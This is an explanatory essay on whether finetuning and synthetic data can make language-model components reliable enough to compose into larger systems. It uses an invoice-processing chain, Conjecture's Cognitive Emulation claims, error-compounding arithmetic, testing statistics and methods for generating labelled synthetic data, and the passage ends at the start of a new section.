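# Whether synthetic data and finetuning can make language-model components reliable enough to compose into larger systems

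## What does it mean to build a system from language-model components?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots, where a single model handles a whole request. Software developers also write ordinary programs that call a language model at particular points, each time for one small job, such as reading the date off a letter or choosing which department should receive a complaint. A component is a language model that does one defined subtask inside a larger program, together with its prompt (the instructions and material that the program sends it) and any extra training for the job. When the output of one component becomes the input of the next, the components form a chain.

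Some developers hope to use finetuning and synthetic data to build large, dependable AI systems from many small components that almost never fail. Finetuning means further training a model that has already learned language in general. The developer supplies examples of one task, or rewards for good answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Few firms have enough correct examples of every small task, so developers often generate them with a program or another model, called the teacher. These generated examples are synthetic data, whereas ordinary data come from records of people's work.

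In internal composition, a single model combines several operations within one answer, as when a chatbot converts a price into another currency and compares it with a budget in the same reply. In external composition, a program passes the output of one model call to the next, and a person can inspect everything passed between them. The proposal to build systems from near-perfect components involves external composition.

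### An invoice chain

Take a British firm that buys parts from abroad and wants software to handle the invoices. The work has five steps:

1. Extract the fields from the text of the invoice: supplier, invoice number, date, currency, total and purchase-order number.
2. Convert the total into pounds at the rate for the invoice date.
3. Match the invoice to a purchase order, which is the firm's own record of what it agreed to buy.
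4. Apply the approval rule, under which a manager must sign off anything above £10,000.
5. Write the entry in the firm's ledger.

Suppose a German supplier bills €48,000, written in German format as 48.000,00. The extraction component treats the full stop as a decimal point and passes on 48. At 85 pence to the euro, the next step correctly converts that to £40.80. The matching step finds the right order by its number. Since £40.80 is far below the limit, no manager sees the invoice, and the last step records a correctly formatted ledger entry with the wrong amount.

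Only one component failed in the run. The per-step error rate (e) is the probability that a component gives a wrong output on a correct input. The four later steps received incorrect inputs, so their outputs don't count as errors under this definition. The run still counts as a failure when measured by the system success rate, which is the probability that the whole chain ends with a correct result.

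A programmer could write the currency conversion and the approval rule in a few lines of ordinary code, which would work the same way every time. Extraction and matching are harder to reduce to rules, because suppliers use different invoice layouts, describe goods in their own words and sometimes leave off the order number. A developer would want a language model for those two steps. Synthetic data is also easy to generate for extraction, because a program can choose a supplier, a date and an amount, print them in any of a hundred layouts, and keep the chosen values as the answer key.

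### Average accuracy and reliability

Developers usually report a component's quality as its average accuracy, the share of test inputs on which it gave the right output. Two components with the same average can differ greatly in how much people should trust them.

Suppose two extraction components each read 990 of 1,000 test invoices correctly. The first component's errors are scattered, and on a second run over the same invoices it would get a different ten wrong. The second component's errors are all on the ten invoices from one supplier, whose layout puts the delivery date where other suppliers put the invoice date. It will keep misreading that supplier's invoices. If that supplier later accounts for a fifth of the firm's invoices, the second component's accuracy will drop from 99% to about 80%, even though the component hasn't changed.

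Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as the component. The first mix to consider is the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of the inputs the model was trained on. Inputs unlike these are out of distribution, and a high score on familiar invoices is weak evidence of how the component will handle them. Reliability requires more than good average accuracy. A reliable component has a low chance of error on every kind of input it will receive in use, and on every run.

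The difference matters less when a person reads each answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to read an invoice may notice that €48 is an odd price for a pallet of machine parts. In a chain, the next component uses the number without checking it, and each added step lowers the chance that the whole run is right.

### Why composition needs a reliable base

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a general case for reliable components by comparing a language model surrounded by code to a computer. He treated the model as the processor, the text it can take in at one time as the working memory, and an external database as the disk. The surrounding code, which developers call scaffolding, is the program. One call to the model, producing perhaps 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), is a single operation, like a processor adding two numbers.

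Millidge acknowledged that the comparison does not hold for the operation itself. In his example, summarising a text, many different outputs are acceptable, so nobody can write down the correct one in advance. The quality varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. Even at the setting that should remove randomness, the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt because of optimisations in the software that runs it on graphics chips.

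A processor's operations follow an exact specification so reliably that programmers can build languages on top of them, and applications on top of those languages, without thinking about the circuits. Each layer can hide the one below only because the lower layer rarely fails. Millidge concluded that individual language-model operations would have to become much more reliable before anyone could build such layers on them. Until then, he wrote, builders would be "always fighting against chaotic divergence".

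He argues from analogy, without measurements, and had the models of early 2023 in mind. Better models since then may have met part of his condition, but the condition is not specific to those early models. He proposed that reliability could come from better models, prompts and tuning, but could also come from heavy layers of error correction, modelled on the codes that repair flipped bits in computer hardware. On that view, a component may go wrong fairly often, provided something around it catches the mistake.

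Millidge was also unsure what the components would be. Engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of one simple gate, but he left open whether language tasks break down into a comparable set of basic operations, and how large that set would be. He expected a debate over whether to chain many simple prompts or use a few complex ones.

### Conjecture's claim

The boldest version of the component approach came from Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022. In *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), the company argued on safety grounds against building ever larger models whose workings nobody understands. It proposed building systems from simpler parts that follow the steps of human reasoning, so that the builders could predict what a system could and couldn't do. Each part could be a neural network or conventional code, as long as it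 worked as described and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

The company expected this to be a slower path to general AI. It did not claim the ideas as its own, and named the research organisation Ought among those who had proposed similar ones. It also announced that it would share few technical details, because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful models they could. This has made the programme hard for outsiders to assess.

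Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) made the approach more concrete. It proposed training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and combining them with regular software and human oversight. The company wrote that for any human-level task, a larger system with a person in the loop would reliably build a module to solve it.

In February 2024, on Conjecture's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that the company broke cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks. He said it used new methods of finetuning, synthetic data and scaffolding to make hybrids of language models and software that could perform these blocks "with perfect accuracy", and then composed the blocks into more complex tasks. According to Leahy, such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but it would always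 complete ten simple tasks in order, and it could repeat any task it could do once, any number of times, without fault.

The last part of that claim is true of ordinary code in the limited sense that the same program gives the same output for the same input. But a program that handles one input correctly may still fail on the next. An extraction component that reads a French invoice correctly a thousand times may misread a German one. Leahy's claim would hold for invoices in general only if "a task" meant reading every invoice the firm might ever receive, and one success cannot show that the component can do that.

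It is also unclear how much of the accuracy was supposed to come from finetuning. The claim was about hybrids, and a hybrid's accuracy can come from the code around the model, such as a check that rejects badly formed dates. Leahy introduced the approach as a vision, but he described the building blocks in the present tense and said the company was already working on such systems with its first enterprise customers. He gave no error rates and did not name the tasks.

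Ten months later, the company gave a more guarded account. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases of work. The first two covered Tactics, a platform for running programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing them. The third was to assemble many components into larger systems without losing control of the complexity. The fourth was to develop new training methods, and the fifth was Cognitive Emulation itself.

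Leahy and Alfour wanted better tools partly because of the difficulty of testing. Engineers can test each piece of a conventional program in isolation, but Leahy and Alfour argued that nobody knows how to do this with a large neural network, and that a change that improves the score on one evaluation often lowers it on another. In a chain, a developer can at least test each component by comparing its inputs with its outputs.

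They acknowledged that combining components can go wrong even when each component works. One of their inspirations was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, or skills, that later skills can reuse. In one run it produced sensible skills for crafting a chest and mining coal. It later produced a skill for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal, which are too specific to be of much use in building later skills.

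The roadmap's position on finetuning is hard to reconcile with the anniversary post's. Leahy and Alfour called existing ways of giving a model new behaviour, including finetuning, terrible, because developers feed the model piles of data and hope that better test scores carry over to the task they care about. They wanted a procedure they called deliberate teaching, in which a developer adds one piece of knowledge at a time, checks how the model has absorbed it and what else has changed, and undoes the step if the result is not what they intended. The full version would require a new kind of model, trained first on patterns of language without facts, which the company could not afford to make. It finetuned existing models instead, aiming to predict how they would generalise from what they had learned.

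They described this research as "highly speculative", though they also reported significant progress and thought they knew how to complete it. The caveat applied to predicting how a model generalises, not to every use of finetuning. Still, a developer who cannot predict how a finetuned component will handle unfamiliar inputs has no basis for promising perfect accuracy on them. Replying to readers of the roadmap, Leahy wrote that he was most confident in its first three phases, which do not include the training research or Cognitive Emulation.

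The programme did not reach its last phase as a public product. In August 2025, Conjecture's product page, *Tactics*, showed that the company was looking for new partners and offering automations that customers could rely on. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and he became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Conjecture appears never to have published an error rate for any of its components, or for a system built from them. The closure is poor evidence that the method failed, since companies close for many reasons. But no public data supports the claim of perfect accuracy, so any test of it has to rely on measurements that other people have made of other systems.

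### Three claims to test

Conjecture's claim bundles together three claims that could turn out differently.

The narrowest claim is that enough finetuning on good synthetic data can make a single language-model component do one narrow subtask almost without error. "Almost" is needed because no finite number of tests can show that an error rate is exactly zero. In the invoice chain, the question is how often the extraction component misreads a field on invoices from both new and familiar suppliers.

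The components must also be reliable when chained together. A developer will normally test each component on clean inputs, but in the running system every component after the first receives the previous one's output, which might contain an order number with a stray space or a supplier's name in an unfamiliar form. Five components that pass their own tests could therefore do worse together than their separate scores suggest. They could also do better, if a later component catches an earlier one's error. For example, if the matching step compared the converted total with the price on the purchase order, it would stop the £40.80 invoice before it reached the ledger.

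The broadest claim is that useful tasks can be divided into components. Each subtask has to be narrow enough to train for, and its output has to include everything the next step needs. Invoice processing is a promising case because it has clear steps and only a short list of fields to pass between them. A dispute with a supplier over faulty parts is less promising, because the firm's second letter should depend on the tone of the reply to the first, the contract, and how badly the firm needs the next delivery. Leahy himself thought that nobody has a theory that predicts which problems suit code and which suit a neural network, and that engineers would have to use as much code as they could and keep the neural parts small.

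If individual components stay imperfect, the kind of error correction Millidge had in mind might still make the whole system reliable. Better components don't help with a task that can't be split into subtasks.

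## How reliable must each component be, and how can that be shown?

The longer the chain, the more reliable each component must be. A component that misreads one invoice in fifty may do well enough in a chain of two steps, but a chain of a hundred such steps would fail most of the time. Elementary probability is enough to calculate the required reliability, but showing that a component meets it is harder because the developer must rule out failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

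### The compounding formula

If each of the n components in a chain has the same error rate e, and one error ruins the run, the system succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The first component is right with probability 1 − e. When it is right, the second receives a correct input and is also right with probability 1 − e, so both are right with probability (1 − e)². Each further component multiplies this probability by 1 − e.

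This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so success at earlier steps does not change the probability of success at the next one. It also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier error.

If each of the five steps in the invoice chain is 98% accurate, the chain succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and roughly 96 of every 1,000 invoices end up wrong. If ordinary code handles the conversion, the approval rule and the ledger entry without error, only extraction and matching can fail, and the success rate rises to 96%.

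When components differ in reliability, the developer multiplies their separate success probabilities, and the least reliable component lowers the system's success rate the most. Four components at 99.9% and one at 95% give a system success rate of 94.6%. Improving the weak component to 99% would raise that rate to 98.6%, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 95%.

Over 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a system success rate of 37%. For a target success rate s over n steps, the allowable error rate per step, e, satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = s, so e = 1 − s^(1/n). A 95% success rate over 100 steps allows an error rate of 0.0513% per step, or about one wrong output in 1,950. Dividing the tolerable failure rate by the number of steps gives nearly the same result (5% ÷ 100 = 0.05%).

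### Horizon length

The same equation shows how long a chain can run with components of a given quality. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the horizon length, n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e). When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the horizon is about 0.69/e for a 50% success rate and about 0.051/e for a 95% success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest chain with at least 50% success | Longest chain with at least 95% success |
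|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | almost 0% | 6 steps | none |
| 98% | 90% | 13% | 34 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 68 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 692 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 95% | 1,385 steps | 102 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 512 steps |

Small gains in accuracy near 100% matter so much because they can remove a large share of the errors, and the horizon depends on the error rate. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point but makes the horizon ten times longer. Going from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth of the errors, and the 50% horizon stays at one step.

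Sinha and colleagues used this to argue that a flattening benchmark score can hide fast progress. If step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is half the size of the first, yet each doubles the horizon. A drop from 99.9% to 99.5% would look like noise on most tests but cut the horizon to a fifth. These figures assume a constant error rate, but in the same researchers' experiments, step accuracy fell as runs grew longer.

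### Recovery

The formula assumes that later steps never correct an error. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption for a repeated operation. It allows a step that receives a wrong input to still produce the right output, with probability at most c.

Let sₙ be the probability that the result is correct after n steps. It can be correct because it was already correct and the next step made no error, which has probability (1 − e)sₙ₋₁. Or it was wrong and the next step repaired it, which has probability at most c(1 − sₙ₋₁). Adding the two gives

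sₙ ≤ (1 − e − c)sₙ₋₁ + c.

If c = 0, this reduces to the compounding formula. If there is any recovery (c > 0), the bound for a long chain settles above zero, at the level where repairs balance new errors. Setting sₙ and sₙ₋₁ both equal to s gives s = c/(c + e). For a chain that starts from a correct input, the bound after n steps is c/(c + e) + (1 − e − c)ⁿ × e/(c + e).

Suppose the error rate e is 1% per step and the chain has 100 steps. Without recovery, the chain succeeds 37% of the time. If each step repairs a wrong input 1% of the time, the bound on the success rate rises to 57%, though it falls toward 50% as the chain gets longer. If each step repairs 10% of wrong inputs, the bound is 91% and stays there for longer chains. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% without recovery would help the 100-step chain about as much.

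Dziri and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion because they were considering a model that recovers by luck within its own answer. If different inputs rarely lead to the same output, lucky recovery is much rarer than error, so c is far smaller than e and the limit is close to zero. The designer of a chain has more control over c, and could raise it by adding a price check at the matching step that sends mismatched invoices back to be read again.

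Recovery still requires access to the right information. A ledger component that receives only the figure £40.80 cannot work out that the invoice was for €48,000. The bound also covers only the final state. If the firm's software had already paid the supplier £40.80, correcting the ledger would not undo the payment.

Errors also compound when steps run side by side. Dziri and colleagues gave a companion result for n separate uses of one operation whose outputs a program then combines. For example, a component might read 100 lines of an invoice and code might add them up. If any line is misread, the total is right only if the mistakes cancel. If they cancel in a fraction q of the cases with errors, the success rate is at most (1 − e)ⁿ + q[1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]. With e and q both at 1%, the success rate for 100 lines is at most about 37%.

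### Errors that do no harm

Some operations give the right result despite almost any error in their input. The approval rule depends only on whether an invoice is above £10,000, so if a component misreads £23,000 as £28,000, the invoice still goes to a manager. If a share h of errors has no effect on the final result, the error rate to use in the formula is e(1 − h). With a 1% error rate and nine in ten errors harmless, the success rate over 100 steps is 90%, compared with 37% if every error matters.

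Whether an error is harmless depends on the steps that follow. A misreading of £23,000 may not change the result of an approval rule, but it would make the ledger wrong. A stray space in an order number doesn't affect the approval rule, but it can cause a step that requires an exact match to fail. Tests of a single component usually mark all such deviations as wrong or ignore them all, and neither practice measures their effect on the chain.

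A correct final result is also weak evidence that earlier errors were harmless. In one of Dziri and colleagues' multiplication tests, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers instead of relying on its working. In external composition, the program passes the intermediate outputs on, so a later component can't ignore them in this way.

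### Uneven difficulty

Suppose a tenth of invoices are hard and have a 10% chance of error at every step, while the rest never cause an error. The average error rate per step is 1%. Over 100 steps, practically all the hard invoices fail and all the easy ones succeed, so the system succeeds on 90% of invoices. If every invoice had a 1% chance of error at each step, the system would succeed on only 37%.

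The averages match, but the errors are no longer independent. A run that has passed its first 20 steps is probably an easy one, so its chance of an error at the next step has dropped from 1% to about 0.13%. This happens only if the difficulty affects the whole run, as when a strange layout causes trouble at every stage. If each step's hard inputs were unrelated to those of the other steps, the result would be 37% again.

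The 90% figure, like average accuracy, depends on the mix of inputs. It would fall to 67% if hard invoices grew to a third of the total.

There is evidence that errors cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems with variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran three small models many times on each version and took the majority answer. For each model, they found a problem in which 81% to 86% of the failures occurred when one variable had a particular value. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept miscalculating with the fraction 2/7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. Taking the majority answer filters out scattered errors, so errors in single runs would be less concentrated.

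A chain of 100 components that are each 99% accurate could therefore succeed on anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs. It reaches 99% if all the components err on the same runs, and 0% if every error falls on a different run. This range narrows as components improve, because the chance that at least one error occurs cannot exceed the sum of the chances of each error. If each component errs on at most 0.05% of the inputs it meets in use, the chain fails on at most 5% of runs, so a developer who can show an error rate that low doesn't need to assume that errors are independent.

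### How many tests

The compounding formula also gives the probability that a component with error rate e passes n independent tests without a failure, which is (1 − e)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5% and the component passes them all, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below e.

A component with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/e, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in n tests therefore puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, since sixty operations without a complication are still compatible with a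 true rate of 5%.

To show that a component meets the 0.0513% error rate a 100-step chain needs, a developer must run about 5,840 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 9,250. A component that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing all 5,840 tests, so a component must be much better than the target to have a fair chance. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need an error rate of about one in 55,000.

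A test of ordinary size gives only a rough estimate of how often a long chain will succeed. If a component gets 10 of 1,000 invoices wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Under the compounding formula, a chain of 100 such components could have a success rate between 16% and 62%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a similar result for tests that look for harmful outputs. It considers how well a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, distinguishes a 0.1% rate of harm from a 0.05% rate. With 520 prompts, the size of one well-known test set, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes only 299 clean tests.

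Testing a whole chain can take far fewer component calls than testing its parts separately. Fifty-nine runs of a 100-step chain without a failure are enough to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, and they take 5,900 component calls. If the chain has 100 different components, testing each one 5,840 times takes 584,000 calls. The whole-chain test also accounts for recovery, harmless errors and clustering without any assumptions about them. However, it requires a known correct answer to check each run against, a failure doesn't show which component was at fault, and 59 inputs are a small sample of those the chain will receive in use.

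Measuring a very low error rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 0.001% to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million runs. Because errors cluster on certain input values, they could reduce this number by testing those values more often. They start with random inputs, note which values appear in the failures, draw those values more often, and repeat. To correct for the bias, they give these failures less weight, so that a failure on an input drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision.

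The method separated models that an ordinary benchmark would have ranked as equals. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time, so both were more than 99.9% accurate. If errors were independent, a chain could run for about 200 steps with gpt-oss-20b, or about 80 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and still succeed 95% of the time. But the search can only find failures among the values that the problem template contains.

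### Wrong answer keys

At these error rates, the test labels have to be wrong less often than the component is. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect component will appear to fail about six times in 5,840 tests.

Public benchmarks are much worse than that. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 popular ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. About 5% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, was faulty, as was 30% or more of some reading-comprehension sets. On most of the original benchmarks, most apparent model errors were due to faulty questions or answer keys.

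Researchers had often attributed the last few per cent of errors on these benchmarks to bad labels and moved on to harder tests. Vendrow and colleagues found that some of these errors were real model failures. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models they tested in early 2025, still had an average error rate of 0.75% on the cleaned questions. Some failures followed odd patterns. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, and did so 20% of the time when the answer was prime.

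Their check misses a wrong label if every model agrees with it, because nobody then inspects the question. The counts are therefore lower limits. The logic puzzle sets had few or no faulty questions because a program wrote both the puzzles and their answers. Program-generated invoices have the same advantage.

### Repeated runs

Running a component once per input doesn't show whether it always fails on certain inputs or sometimes fails on all of them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. This is stricter than the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

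To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task several times and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. 27 of the 28 pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 96%.

Yao and colleagues tested agents, which are models that choose their own actions and call software tools, on simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded on all eight for 0.61⁸, or about 2%, of the tasks. The gap between 2% and 25% is another sign that the tasks varied in difficulty, with the agent nearly always completing some and rarely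 completing others.

A high pass^k does not by itself show that a component is reliable. Of the two 99% accurate extraction components compared earlier, the one with scattered errors would have a pass^8 of about 92%, while the one that always misreads the same supplier would score 99%. Pass^k measures repeatability, so a component can score high by repeatedly answering correctly on an unrepresentative set of inputs. A developer also needs a list of the inputs that fail every time.

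Repeated runs are also useful when a developer retrains a component. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a system by counting the tasks that only the old version solves on every run and those that only the new version does. Both kinds of change can occur while the average score stays the same. However, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published agent scores too often rest on a single run.

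As Millidge pointed out, outputs can vary even when the developer sets a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the main cause, which researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

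This variation should matter less for a component that assigns high probability to its answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several models and chips, and found it negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Software can remove the variation, but it can also slow the system down. *LLM-42* (2026) measured one case in which a single request that required repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

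*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the software that served the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. The developer should therefore test a component on the software that will run it in use. Removing this variation would make the component's outputs repeatable, but it would not make them correct.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

The broadest recent measurements are of general-purpose agents rather than narrow components. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. It defines 12 measures of whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, still works when conditions change, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm.

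They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. They deliberately kept consistency separate from accuracy because an agent that fails predictably is easier to plan around than one that fails at random.

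One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. It also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and from 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

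None of the agents was trained for one narrow subtask, so these results do not test the component proposal. They weaken the hope that more capable models will automatically be reliable. They also give some support for using narrow tasks, because reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and hardly at all on the open-ended questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that structure makes consistent behaviour easier, but noted that differences between the benchmarks could also explain the gap. They used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each.

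They also kept safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents, since most of their failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. The invoice firm would rather have ten misspelt supplier names than one payment to the wrong account, but the ten misspellings would raise its per-step error rate more. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 300,000 tests with no such failure.

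*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method for getting more information from each run. The earlier recovery calculation used two states, right and wrong, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. This method uses more states, such as planning or waiting for a tool, and estimates the probabilities from records of an agent's runs. It then predicts how often the agent will succeed within any given number of steps. It also tests whether the next move depends only on the current state, and warns the developer when it doesn't. On records from seven controlled simulations, its predictions came within about five percentage points of the observed success rates. It has not yet been tested on the raw records of a standard agent benchmark.

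### The blind spots of synthetic tests

If a developer generates the 5,840 perfectly labeled test invoices they need, the confidence bounds apply only to invoices like the generated ones. Kaur says that test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and that this condition is separate from the number of tests, so no number of unrepresentative tests can satisfy it.

A test score is most misleading when the same program produces both the training data and the test. Suppose the program omits credit notes, which look like invoices but record money owed to the customer. The component never sees one in training or in the test, so it can score perfectly and still book refunds as bills. Similarly, if a teacher model supplies the answers and misreads a date format, the component learns the same misreading, and a test labelled by that teacher marks it as correct.

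Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, raises the closely related concern that the signals developers use to train agents and those they use to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. It presents this as an open problem and does not measure its size.

Testing on a modest number of real inputs, labeled by someone who didn't help build the generator, gives some protection against cases the generator misses. Suppose the generator covers 99% of the invoices the firm receives, and the component makes no errors on those but fails on half of the rest. Its true error rate is 0.5%, about ten times what a 100-step chain can tolerate. A million generated invoices would produce no failures, while 600 real ones drawn at random would have a 95% chance of producing at least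 one.

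## How is synthetic training data made, and how are its answers kept correct?

To train the extraction component, the invoice firm needs thousands of invoices, each with a label (the answer the component should learn to give). Clerks could label real invoices, but that is slow, and real invoices contain private information such as bank details. The firm can instead generate examples, using methods that differ mainly in where the label comes from. Each method allows different kinds of labeling errors.

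### Programs that generate exact answers

The most dependable method is the one sketched earlier for extraction, in which a program chooses the values before it prints the invoice. It could work like this:

1. Draw the field values at random: a supplier, an invoice number, the date 3 April 2026, the currency EUR, the total 48000.00 and an order number.
2. Save these values in one standard format as the label.
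3. Pick a layout and a country, and convert each value to the form it takes on the page. In German format, the total becomes 48.000,00.
4. Print the converted values into the layout.

The label cannot contain a misreading, because no step in making it reads the page. The program can also print the same total as 48,000.00 or 48 000,00, so the developer can generate as many examples as they want of the confusion that let the £40.80 invoice through.

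*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) uses a public dataset of 75,000 synthetic Spanish electricity invoices. A simulator drew the values from official statistics, and a program inserted them into templates based on real invoices from companies such as Iberdrola and Endesa.

The labels were exact but did not always match the documents. Each label file listed all 107 possible fields, but each layout showed only 51 to 75 of them. Some fields marked as present were empty, and the software that converted the invoices to text missed anything in the margins or inside images. Training on such labels would reward a component for inventing values. Gómez and Sánchez had to list the fields that a reader could find in each layout.

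A label can also be exact even when the input doesn't determine it. If an invoice gives the date as 03/04/2026 and nothing on the page indicates the country, the date could be 3 April or 4 March. The number 48.000 means forty-eight thousand in German format, but on an English-language invoice from Kuwait it could mean forty-eight dinars, because dinar amounts are written with three decimal places.

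Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, built a check for such ambiguity into their generator. They were working on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their program assembled 12,000 rules from standard parts and ran them to get exact answers. For each puzzle, it also tried similar rules, which were up to eight of the nearest ones in the collection and every variant that differed in a single part. It accepted the puzzle only if the similar rules gave wrong answers on at least two of its six pairs. A developer could do the same for invoices by reading each generated page under every country's conventions and discarding any page that fits more than one.

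### Inputs written to fit an answer

Templates can't imitate everything suppliers write. A letter might say that "the second half of the €96,000 is now due" without stating the figure 48,000. To produce language like this, a developer can have a program choose the answer and a language model write the input around it, which is called inverse generation. The method relies on what Patel (2025), in *Leveraging Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, calls task asymmetry, meaning that one direction of a task can be much easier than the other. For example, writing a letter that mentions a given order number is easier than finding the order number in someone else's letter.

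In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) used inverse generation to train models that extract facts from text. They drew small sets of connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked an OpenAI model to write a text that expressed those facts and no others. The model could write these texts, but it could not extract the facts from a text because it had not learned the database's names for things and relations. The method produced 1.8 million training examples.

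Here the label lists the facts the model was told to express, so it is right only if the model followed its instructions. To measure this, the researchers had people list the facts expressed in 50 of the generated texts. For the model that wrote the training set, the labels contained only 57% of the facts in the texts, and the texts expressed 70% of the facts in the labels. A better model reached 85% and 78%. Even the weaker model's texts matched their labels better than those in REBEL, the largest existing dataset, which scored 29% and 56%.

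Fewer errors get through with an invoice, because code can search the text for the chosen total and order number and discard the example if either is missing. This check doesn't catch extra details the model made up, such as a second date.

Inverse generation also works for arithmetic. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) made new puzzles from solved ones by replacing two of the numbers with unknowns. For example, 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24 would become a × b − 10 × 8 = 24. Since 26 and 4 also satisfy this equation, 26, 4, 10 and 8 form a new puzzle with a known solution.

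### Variations on a real example

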